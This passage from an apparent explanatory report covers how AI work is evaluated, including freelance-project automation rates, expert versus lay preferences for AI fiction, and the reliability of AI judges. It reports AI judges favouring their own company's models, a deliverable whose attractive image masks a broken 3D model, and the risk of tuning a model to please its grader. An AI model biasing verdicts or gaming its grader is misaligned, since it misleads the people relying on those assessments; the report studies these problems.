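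The models themselves clearly improved too. The three July models worked under similar conditions apart from the budget, and Fable 5 passed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. Hinchcliffe estimates that the top score doubles roughly every three months, but warns against projecting that rate forward. Fable 5.2's score can double only once more because a percentage can't exceed 100.

### What the passes are worth

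The projects Manus completed in 2025 were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so it mostly passed on cheaper ones. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable version of each project) / (total human price)

Suppose a client has ten projects for which professionals charge $200 each, and an AI completes one of them for $10. The total falls from $2,000 to $1,810, so autoflation is 9.5%. But the client wouldn't know in advance which project the AI could do. If the client pays $10 for each of the ten attempts, the saving is only 5%, and someone still has to check the results.

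Failed attempts can therefore make an AI expensive per accepted project even if each attempt is cheap. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, it would have spent about $950 for each accepted one, including the failed attempts, which is more than the average professional's fee. It actually spent less, because the Center for AI Safety chose a budget that most projects would not exhaust.

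### How the relative score can rise while almost everything fails

In 2025 Manus had a relative score of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. That gap means evaluators would rank Manus's work higher about 64% of the time, although both agents failed on more than 97% of the projects. For example, a crudely drawn animation of the right length is closer to acceptable than an eight-second clip, even though no client would pay for either.

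An example shows how acceptance rates and preference ratings can diverge. Suppose each deliverable has a mark, and clients accept anything with 80 or more. Each model's marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and each new model averages 12 marks more than the one before. Each new model then beats its predecessor on about 80% of projects, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 240 points.

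| Model | Average mark | Relative score | Accepted per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 56 | 240 | 1 |
| Third | 68 | 480 | 12 |
| Fourth | 80 | 720 | 50 |

Progress is steady throughout, but the second model gains one accepted project and the fourth gains nearly 40. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would think that AI was barely improving and then suddenly improved a lot. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% may partly have happened this way, with many projects getting close to acceptable before they crossed the threshold.

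However, the relative score can't replace the acceptance test, even when human work is included in the comparisons. Manus's score of 509 against the human score of 1000 implies that it would beat the human work about 5.6% of the time, which is more than twice its actual automation rate.

### Why GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% here

GPT-5.5 was evaluated on both tests in 2026, so the gap between its scores can't be due to a difference between models. In both tests, evaluators compare its work with a professional's, but they judge different tasks and answer different questions.

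Asking whether a client would accept the work probably explains little of the gap between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval scores, and may even narrow it. GDPval counts work that is slightly worse than a professional's but still usable as a loss, and many of GPT-5's losses were like this. Scores on GDPval's tasks might therefore have been higher under an acceptance test, if clients accept most work that is merely usable.

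The Remote Labor Index is stricter than GDPval in one respect. An evaluator who finds a missing file or a broken 3D model can fail the project immediately, whereas a GDPval grader might still prefer a flawed AI version if the human version has worse problems. Researchers could test this directly by asking each benchmark's evaluators the other benchmark's question.

The tasks differ much more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index is mainly visual and audio work, in which an agent has to operate specialised software and then see or hear whether the result is right. The successes in 2025 fit this explanation, since they included report writing, code for interactive charts, simple audio editing and images for advertisements.

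Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects, which take professionals about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. A professional may quickly transcribe a piece of music that an AI can't transcribe at all, while a model can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Length may still matter among projects of the same kind, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores.

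### Whether the projects represent remote work

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing partly because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the automation rate. GPT-5.5 passed 15 of the 240 projects, or 6.25%. If the index had another 60 writing projects and GPT-5.5 passed 80% of them, its rate would be 21%.

Other exclusions favour the AI. The index has no projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. It also leaves out anything that evaluators can't view in a web browser, such as desktop software. Brand and Burnham think this is why the index emphasises multimedia.

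Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that their projects are typical in length, which matched the average for 275 Upwork jobs. Their evidence that the kinds of work are typical is weaker. They had a language model classify the names of Upwork's categories, so a rare category counted as much as a popular one, and they acknowledge that real jobs lean more towards software. Scale AI argues instead that freelance projects show most clearly what an agent can do alone, because they are complete and self-contained. This is a good reason to use them, but choosing such projects makes the automation rate a poor estimate of the share of remote jobs that AI could take over.

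### Whether the agents had the right tools

Brand and Burnham suspect that the first tests understated what AI could do. Some agents had a Linux desktop, which doesn't run software a professional designer might use, such as Photoshop or Fusion 360. Others had to rely on separate models for images, speech and video. Brand and Burnham note that such an agent is limited by the video model's weaknesses, such as garbled text.

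The index's developers said they had since added software and extended the time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had these improvements and still produced acceptable work on only about 4% of projects, so poor tools alone can't explain the low early scores. The much larger changes of July 2026, especially the reviewing agent, probably helped more, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish scores for the same model with and without that agent.

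### Whether evaluators can stand in for the client

The evaluators didn't order the work and lose nothing if they accept a bad deliverable. Brand and Burnham question whether the evaluators judge as a paying customer would or go by superficial features. The evaluators' training addresses this with instructions to take the client's perspective and examples of common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images or a house that changes between views.

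One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how appearances can mislead an evaluator. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images made from it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model. An evaluator who opened only the picture could easily have accepted the work, but the client would have discovered the problem when trying to edit the model.

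A real client might also be more forgiving than the evaluators. Freelancers can ask what the client wants and revise a draft, and some of the human deliverables may have benefited from that. The agents were told not to ask questions, and their only feedback came from another AI. A client could have sent back a nearly finished logo with two corrections and accepted the next version, but the index counts the first version as a failure. To check the evaluators, researchers could show a sample of the AI deliverables to the people who originally paid for the work and ask whether they would have accepted them.

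## Literary writing judged by trained writers and by ordinary readers

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators have to guess what a client would accept, but judging fiction requires less guessing because the reader is the client. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed expert and lay voters the same pairs of passages, one by a trained writer and one by an AI. At first, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the lay readers leaned towards the AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on individual authors' books, both groups preferred the AI's writing.

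### Writing in someone else's voice

The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Five doctoral students in English literature helped the researchers choose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz, and a real passage by each to imitate. Writers got 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what happens in the passage.

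The human writers were 28 people from leading US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three of them imitated each author, producing 150 human passages.

For the first comparison, the researchers used prompting, which anyone with a chatbot can do. They gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions as the humans. For the second, they used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passage that copy would later have to imitate. Each copy wrote one passage,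 which was compared with all three human versions.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage, since they trained on an author's complete works while the humans received 20 samples. The researchers also regenerated AI passages that left out required content, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and logical slips. MFA students don't normally imitate other writers. Because the task was imitation, a win for the AI is weaker evidence about how it would do against novelists writing in their own voices.

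### Who voted, and on what

The 28 MFA writers were also the expert voters, though they never voted on their own work. The lay voters were 516 college graduates from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each pair got three expert votes and about 20 lay votes on each of two questions. For quality, voters saw the two unlabelled passages and chose the better-written one. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the version closer to it. They could not choose a tie.

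Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded people who used AI to write their reasons or who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Most people take three or four minutes to read 900 words, so the 30-second minimum would have excluded only the most careless.

### What an odds ratio of 8 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. On style, the experts chose the fine-tuned AI's passage 200 times and the human's 70 times:

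odds of choosing the AI = 200 / 70 = 2.86

odds of choosing the human = 70 / 200 = 0.35

odds ratio = 2.86 / 0.35 = 8.16

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything above 1 favours the AI. The ratio of 8.16 means the experts chose the AI a little under three times as often, not eight times, because each vote counts twice, once for the winner and once against the loser. The table therefore adds the AI's share of the votes, which is easier to compare with the win rates in other tests.

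| AI and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI's share | Lay readers: odds ratio | Lay readers: AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, which includes 516 lay readers and shows a clear difference between the two groups after fine-tuning, especially on quality. An earlier analysis with fewer lay readers found no significant difference.

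The groups also disagreed about which prompted model wrote best. The next table shows how often each model's passage beat the human's on quality.

| Prompted model | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% |

The experts chose Claude's passages more than twice as often as GPT-4o's, while lay readers hardly distinguished between the two. Each model was compared with different human passages, and the ones compared with Claude's may have been weaker. But both groups read the same pairs, so that can't easily explain why only the experts preferred Claude so strongly over GPT-4o.

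A public ranking would have hidden the disagreement between trained writers and lay readers. Pooling all votes on the quality of the prompted passages gives the AI a 53% win rate, because lay readers cast 19 of every 22 votes. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that a prompted chatbot wrote slightly better than MFA students, although the MFA students preferred the human passages by almost three to one.

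### How much each group agreed with itself

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the chance-corrected kappa for more than two voters.

| AI and question | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The experts agreed more closely than GDPval's professionals did (a kappa of 0.67 against roughly 0.34), which is surprising for something as subjective as prose. Their kappa implies that all three experts picked the same passage in about three quarters of the pairs. Two lay readers agreed on the same question about 63% of the time, compared with 58% by chance.

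The figures suggest that the lay readers mildly preferred the AI's version in most pairs, despite their low agreement. Random votes would have given the AI 50%, but it got 70%. The experts thought the AI clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others, and these verdicts largely cancelled out in their average of 58%.

Their agreement also makes the 58% on quality after fine-tuning less certain than its published confidence interval of 52% to 64% suggests. That interval accounts for one reader judging many pairs, but not for three experts judging the same pair, which matters for the same reason as GDPval's nine votes per task. A rough correction widens the interval to 49% to 67%, which includes 50%, so the experts may have had no real preference on quality. The interval for the 74% on style stays above 50% after the same correction.

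### Clichés and other signs of AI writing

Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the experts changed their minds because they had earlier been reacting to recognisable habits of AI prose. To test this, the researchers used Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that an AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

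Among the prompted pairs, experts had a 69% chance of choosing a passage for quality if its Pangram score was low (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a 31% chance if the score was high (0.9). For lay readers, the chance rose from 44% at the low score to 56% at the high score, so they slightly favoured text that looked like AI writing. After fine-tuning, high scores no longer made experts less likely to choose a passage.

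This result explains less than it seems to, because Pangram separated the prompted passages from the human ones almost perfectly. Its score was therefore nearly equivalent to an "AI" label, and the result mostly repeats the finding that experts preferred the human passages. Only one of the 30 fine-tuned passages (3%) scored high, so there is very little data for estimating how experts react to high scores after fine-tuning.

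The analysis of clichés is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, two of the researchers independently decided which ones were clichés, and the researchers measured the share of words they took up. In the prompted pairs, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' votes, and all the measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3%, which could easily be zero. So clichés were part of what put the experts off, but most of what did was something the researchers did not measure.

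The experts' written reasons give some idea of what that was. In one passage, in the style of Tony Tulathimutte, a man agonises over an email telling everyone he knows that he is gay, and then gets mild, friendly replies. The prompted GPT-4o compared his subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to an overcooked noodle. All three experts preferred the human version. Two complained about the noodle and two about the tarot cards, and one objected that the ending explained what the scene had already shown. When they compared the fine-tuned version with the same human passage, all three chose the AI. Two praised its narrative voice, and the third liked its humour and thought its ending stronger. (Readers in general did not find it much like Tulathimutte. It won only 18% of the votes on style, the lowest figure for any of the 30 authors.)

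### Missed faults or different tastes

Experts may see faults that other readers overlook, and they may also have a professional taste that the audience doesn't share. Votes alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The same problem arose with the software engineers on Scale Showdown, who rated Claude higher than other people did.

Some of the experts' complaints seem to identify real faults in the writing. One expert asked why reactions would "unspool" in technicolor, and anyone who thinks about that image can see that it is muddled. Lay readers' preference for GPT-4o's work on quality also rose from 62% to 70% after fine-tuning, so they may have disliked some of the same things, though much less. However, the fine-tuned passages covered fewer authors, which could account for part of the rise.

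But preferring restraint to ornament is a taste that writing programmes teach. The experts all came from a small set of prestigious American programmes, so their high agreement could come from shared training as much as from sharper reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues could learn more by showing lay readers the experts' criticisms and asking them to vote again. Readers who changed their vote had probably missed something the first time. If readers saw the criticism that the noodle simile was overwrought and still liked it, they would differ from the experts in taste.

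### When the reader is the customer

A publisher who wants to know what will sell should mostly care about the lay vote. So should a US court deciding whether copying a book was fair use, which is the question Chakrabarty and colleagues had in mind. Courts consider the effect of the copying on the market for the original, and that depends on what buyers would accept as a substitute. A creative writing graduate's opinion of the prose matters here only as far as it predicts what buyers will do.

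It is less clear that these lay readers were the right judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe them as broadly representative of people who buy books, but selected them for having a degree and a good record on Prolific, and paid them about $15 an hour to read literary fiction that many of them might never choose. Regular buyers of Han Kang's novels could have voted more like the experts. A page is also a small sample of a book, and similes that seem vivid at first may become tiresome over many chapters.

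The votes were blind, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether the preference survives when readers know which passage is the AI's. It may not, because someone who pays for a Margaret Atwood novel presumably wants her to have written it. But the researchers point out that price could matter more than disclosure. Producing 100,000 words with a fine-tuned model cost a median of $81 before any editing, while their MFA writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

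The expert vote is more useful to people who need professional approval, such as a novelist hoping to impress an editor or a magazine with a reputation for good prose. An AI company could reasonably want both votes, reported separately.

### When the customer can't check the work

Someone who enjoys a story has already got most of what they wanted from it, but a patient can be delighted with an answer, follow it and get worse without ever learning that the answer was the cause. Much of medicine and law consists of what economists call credence goods, services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, so the argument for trusting the customer's vote is much weaker there than it is for fiction.

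Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared trained and untrained people's judgements of AI emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 answer 30 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two raters from a university counselling programme assessed 60 of the 90 replies, and 94 American adults on Prolific rated all 90, with about three people rating each reply.

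Both groups noted which of nine behaviours each reply contained. Three were classed as "endorsement": agreeing with the user's explanation of events, agreeing with their moral judgement of other people, and heightening the emotion. For example, if a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite, a reply that treats the spite as fact endorses an interpretation that may be wrong.

Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 instances. A majority of lay raters found it in 18 of those, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%. The lay raters also rated the three kinds of reply almost equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4, with 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. But when AI judges assessed a larger set of nearly 9,000 replies, they found that the friend accepted the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the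 therapist did. A ranking based on people's helpfulness ratings would not have shown this difference.

The trained raters are an unreliable standard, however. Their agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Endorsement can also be the right response, for instance when someone has been treated badly. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether it did any harm, or ask the trained raters which reply was better. The study shows that laypeople often miss something trained people notice, but it does not show that laypeople prefer worse replies.

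Older evidence deals more directly with wrong answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded an earlier model's answers to 150 medical questions. Laypeople who did not know the source rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as doctors' answers. But patients can be more critical. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel compared replies to messages from people with cancer. On medical decisions, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were "slightly trustworthy" or worse, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

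Legal clients have a similar difficulty. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates, half of them studying law, read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then wrote requests for advice from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the others included 68.1%. Nobody judged legal advice in this experiment, but a client who doesn't know which facts decide a case will probably struggle to notice when an answer ignores one.

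Professionals also differ among themselves, so asking them does not remove the problem. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared unlabelled case assessments by AMIE, a medical AI from Google, with those of the doctors who had written up the cases. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred the AI in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55%, and residents, who are still in training, in 67%. The overall preference for the AI, 52.7%, depends on how many of each group took part. As with the MFA writers, the consultants may have seen more faults or preferred the way their peers write.

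Even senior clinicians may not prefer the safer answer. Stanford HAI found that clinicians on MedArena explained their votes by depth, detail and clarity more often than by factual accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) draws on a much larger collection of 26,804 blind choices by clinicians, along with their separate ratings of clinical quality, and concludes that such choices are a poor proxy for safety. A hospital choosing a model would do better to have clinicians check the answers separately for dangerous errors and to ask patients whether they can understand them.

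## AI judges in place of expert voters

Many evaluators replace human voters with an AI judge, a language model that compares two outputs, because it is much faster and cheaper. Having professionals compare one model's work on GDPval would take roughly 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. An AI judge can also compare a new model's work with that of many earlier ones.

The judge gets the request, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, and picks the better deliverable. Software first converts the files into a form that a language model can process. In GDPval-AA, an AI-judged version of GDPval, the judge receives each document both as text and as images of its pages, so it can check the numbers in a table and whether the table runs off the page.

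Language models tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Evaluators can put the two answers in random order, or run every comparison twice with the order swapped. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, run both orders and record a tie if the winner changes.

### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, to compare deliverables as their professionals did. OpenAI lets anyone use it on GDPval's public tasks. The grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves, both measured with a score that gives half credit for near misses.

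The five-point gap between the grader and the experts is about a third of the experts' agreement beyond chance. Random verdicts would score about 56%. The grader scored about 10 points above that, and the experts about 15.

A good grader could also score higher than 70.8%. If the profession split 82 to 18 on every deliverable, two experts picked at random would agree about 70% of the time, but a grader that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with a random expert 82% of the time. Agreement between experts is therefore a low target for an AI judge, and this judge scored below it.

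Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 tasks out of these figures because the grader could not reliably handle them. It has no internet access and handles sounds other than speech poorly. Three of the 12 were software developer tasks that required programming languages other than Python. GDPval has five public tasks per occupation, so the grader can judge software developers' work on only two.

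The AI grader also agreed less with the experts about work from OpenAI's more capable models. Experts disagree more with one another about strong models too, because the models' work is harder to tell from a professional's. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on other companies' models, so the difficulty of judging good work is probably not the whole explanation. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses, and they still recommend human experts as judges.

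### Why the direction of the errors matters

An AI judge can agree with experts most of the time and still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose experts compare the work of two models, X and Y, with professionals' work on 100 tasks per model. They prefer X's work to the professional's 45 times and Y's work to the professional's 48 times. Two AI judges then grade the same work, and each disagrees with the experts on ten tasks per model.

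The first judge makes ten errors about each model, five in the model's favour and five against it. The second judge was made by the same company as X, and eight of its ten errors about X are in X's favour.

| Model | Wins according to experts | Judge with balanced errors | Judge that favours X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 | 45 | 51 |
| Y | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Both judges agree with the experts 90% of the time, but the second ranks X above Y and above the professionals. An average agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a judge can rank models. The agreement rate for each company's models and the direction of the errors are more useful.

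### GDPval-AA

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on GDPval's 220 public tasks. Its ranking uses no human votes. It also leaves out the professionals' deliverables, because each match compares two AI models. A model can therefore score high by beating other models even if its work is worse than a professional's.

According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis has each model attempt each task once, as an agent in the firm's own software, Stirrup. The model can search the web, run code and view images if it can process them. It has up to 250 turns, each consisting of one message and any tools it uses, and then submits its files or gives up. Running every model in the same software makes the comparison fairer but less representative of the products people use.

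The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Only one of them judges each match, so the others can't outvote it, but each judge's quirks affect the overall ranking less than they would if it judged every match. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini because it can process those files directly, so on those tasks the other judges can't offset any preference it might have for Google's models.

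The first matches give each model a wide range of tasks, judges and opponents. Later matches mostly pair models with similar scores, because a match that one model is almost certain to win provides little new information.

### How the scale and the judges have changed

According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first version allowed 100 turns and had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Version 2 replaced it on 15 June 2026, adding a new score scale and giving the agents more software. The current version, 2.1, changed only how the scale works, so the longer limit and the panel were probably part of version 2. The panel's members have changed since then, because one of them, Claude Opus 5, did not come out until July.

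Changing the AI judge can greatly change a model's score and rank. Kargi and Salinas give an example from Arena-Hard, an AI-judged test in which every model faces the same opponent. Gemini 2.5 won 79% of its contests and ranked second with one judge, but won 49% and ranked eighth with another. The published margins of error were about two percentage points because they covered chance in the sample of questions but not the choice of judge.

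Version 2.1 fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points, and every other score is relative to that. It also replaces the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges. In its usual form, the chance that a judge prefers A's work is

q × P + (1 − q) × (1 − P)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins and q is the judge's reliability. If A is 200 points ahead, P is 0.76. A judge with a reliability of 0.9 would then choose A about 71% of the time. The ordinary model would read 71% as a lead of only about 155 points, so Crowd-BT spreads the scores out. A 100-point lead on GDPval-AA therefore no longer means winning 64% of the judges' decisive verdicts. Artificial Analysis found that the change largely preserved the order of the models.

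### GDPval-AA's results in November 2026

The scores below are from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* as of 26 November 2026, using each model's best setting.

| Model | Score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |

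The leader's interval overlaps with those of the next four models, so there is no clear winner. Fable 5.2 scored 1753 at its second-highest effort setting, 77 points lower than at its highest. That drop is larger than the 57-point gap between first and sixth place, so a model run at a lower effort setting may not hold the rank it has here.

Claude models hold nine of the top 15 places, and one of the three judges is also a Claude model. Even a modest preference by that judge for Claude's work could change the order at the top. If Claude Opus 5 chose Claude's work in 60% of evenly matched contests and the other two judges were neutral, Claude models would win 53% of those contests overall. That equals about 23 points on the ordinary scale, more than twice the nine-point gap between first and second place.

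But favouritism can't explain most of the ranking. Meta and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, have no model on the panel but hold second and third place. OpenAI has a model on the panel, but none of its models is in the top 15.

A bigger problem is that Artificial Analysis doesn't report how often the panel agrees with professionals about GDPval's tasks. OpenAI's grader was tested against experts, but a different set of judges may do better or worse. Artificial Analysis has removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index, its combined score for AI models, and now runs it as a separate test.

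### Whether judges favour their own work

In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The figure is relative, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%. That would move the model from about 70 points behind its opponents to about 130 ahead on the Arena scale.

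An AI judge that disagrees with human voters may be right, since it may catch errors that lay voters miss. Measuring bias therefore requires separate evidence of how good the answers are. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert annotations for this, with more than 5,000 prompts and answers and nine AI judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality of the answers justified. They also favoured other models from the same company, so keeping a model from judging its own work isn't enough. The study found this bias in only some of the judges, and the models are now old.

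Some apparent self-preference may occur because the model can't do the task it is judging. For example, a model that gets a tax calculation wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one because it can't do the calculation, and it might have chosen the same wrong total if another model had produced it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this, and only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

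That is useful for understanding judges, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the ranking. A judge will reward its own model for misconceptions they share, whether or not it recognises the work as its own. A panel of judges from several companies helps only if the judges have different misconceptions.

Epoch AI, which graded models' work by hand, found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is the most worrying result for occupational rankings, because it suggests that an AI judge could rate AI as equal to professionals too early. The finding depends on Epoch AI's graders being right about which work was better. GDPval-AA avoids this problem because it includes no human work, but it can arise in every comparison OpenAI's automated grader makes.

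### Poor verdicts, good rankings

AI judges also have trouble with shorter texts. In SciArena, the best AI judge matched the researchers' choices 65.1% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 82% of the time. The gap is approximate because the two figures may not cover the same comparisons, but it is much wider than the five-point gap in GDPval. That could be because SciArena's researchers agreed more often than GDPval's experts did, so the AI judge had a higher agreement rate to match.

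A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models well if its errors average out. Kargi and Salinas tested this with eight AI judges, each comparing answers from about 25,000 Arena battles among 55 models. The judges scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the answer with the higher average won.

On single battles, the judges agreed with the human voters only a little more often than chance, with a kappa between 0.15 and 0.23. Their rankings of the 55 models were much closer to the human ranking, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. This is partly because the models differ widely in strength, which makes most pairs easy to order. The same judges could do much worse at ranking only the top ten models.

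Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better* that when questions have known answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is some reassurance about the method, but most deliverables have no single correct version, so it is hard to know how far the finding applies to a slide deck or a care plan.

### Correcting the size of the gaps

The AI judges in Kargi and Salinas's test ranked the models in mostly the right order but exaggerated the differences between them. They scored strong models too high and weak ones too low, with an average error between 28 and 63 points, depending on the judge.

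The reason seems to be that the ranking counts every win equally. Suppose one model's answers are usually slightly better than another's. Human voters might choose them 60% of the time, which implies a lead of 70 points. An AI judge that detects the small difference more consistently might choose them 80% of the time, which would increase the lead to 240 points.

Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced wins and losses with probabilities:

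probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × s))

Here s is the difference between the two answers' average scores, and β controls how much a given difference counts. They choose β so that the probabilities fit human votes. If β is 0.5, an answer that scores 8 against another's 2 is credited with 95% of a win, and one that scores 9 against 8 is credited with 62%. With this change, the average error for models left out of the fitting fell to 17.9 points.

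This is a big improvement, but the top 15 models in Arena's software ranking in November 2026 were within 22 points of each other. An AI-judged score with a typical error of 18 could put a new model almost anywhere among them.

Kargi and Salinas show this uncertainty using conformal prediction. For each of 54 models that already have human scores, they measure how many standard errors separate the AI-judged score from the human score, then take the 50th smallest of these distances. The interval for a new model extends that many standard errors on either side of its AI-judged score, and should contain the human score about 90% of the time. Unlike the margins on Arena-Hard, this interval allows for disagreement between the judge and people as well as for chance.

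The guarantee holds only if the new model resembles the earlier ones. It could fail for a model with an unusual style or one that its developer had tuned to please the judge. It also applies to the score Arena's public voters would give, not the quality of the work. A version for professional work would need expert votes on dozens of models, but GDPval's first round covered seven.

### Arena's AutoEval

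On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before enough people have voted. It covers text, image understanding, image generation and code. Arena suggests using it to pick out the most promising models from a large group before running a full test with live voters.

For image generation, AutoEval uses a reward model, which is trained to predict what people will prefer. Arena trained it on more than 3 million pairs of images, each with one image marked as preferred. It scores each image separately, so a new model's images don't have to appear next to a competitor's. Arena reports that its model beat the next best reward model by more than nine points on MMRB2, Meta's public test of such predictions.

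A reward model trained on public votes learns the public's preferences, including any preference for long or attractive answers. It may therefore predict Arena's legal ranking quite well but be no better than Arena's voters at spotting legal errors. Developers can also train their models on public votes. In October 2026, Arena used 5 million votes to train an image model, FLUX.2-dev, which rose to second place on Arena's own public ranking. If a developer trained a model against the reward model that later graded it, the score would be a less reliable measure of quality.

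### What AI judges are good enough for

AI judges are good enough to find large differences. A developer can use one to check whether the latest version of a model is much worse than the previous one, and a company choosing among 30 models can use one to discard the weakest 20. A wrong verdict does little harm in these cases because people will look at the remaining candidates anyway.

AI judges are also better suited to narrow questions than to choosing an overall winner. For a test of legal work called Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis has three AI judges check each deliverable against a rubric with a median of 55 criteria. Another AI judge then looks for claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a further judge reviews each objection. A single serious fabrication reduces the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis added this check after studies by Harvey,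 a legal AI company, found that when experts chose between thorough answers, a main reason for rejecting one was that it contained invented content. A person can verify the judges' findings against the case file. The check doesn't cover citations to statutes or earlier cases, which a lawyer would still have to look up.

AI judges are not good enough to decide between models a few points apart, especially if one of the models has the same developer as the judge. They also cannot establish that AI has matched professionals, since that depends on what professionals would accept.

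An evaluator who can't afford a full set of expert votes can buy a small one and use it to correct the AI judge's win rate. Suppose the judge gives a model a 60% win rate over 2,000 comparisons. Experts regrade 200 of these for about $17,000 and find a 54% win rate, compared with the judge's 62% on the same 200. The judge's rate was eight points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 52%.

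The correction removes a shared bias but can't make up for a judge that is often wrong. If the judge agrees with experts on 66% of verdicts, close to the score of GDPval's grader, even the best weighting of its 2,000 verdicts and the 200 expert votes is about as precise as 220 expert votes alone. With 90% agreement, it would be as precise as about 470. The AI judge would therefore save experts very little time in measuring a win rate against professionals until it agreed with the experts much more often.

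## How style and rising standards change public votes

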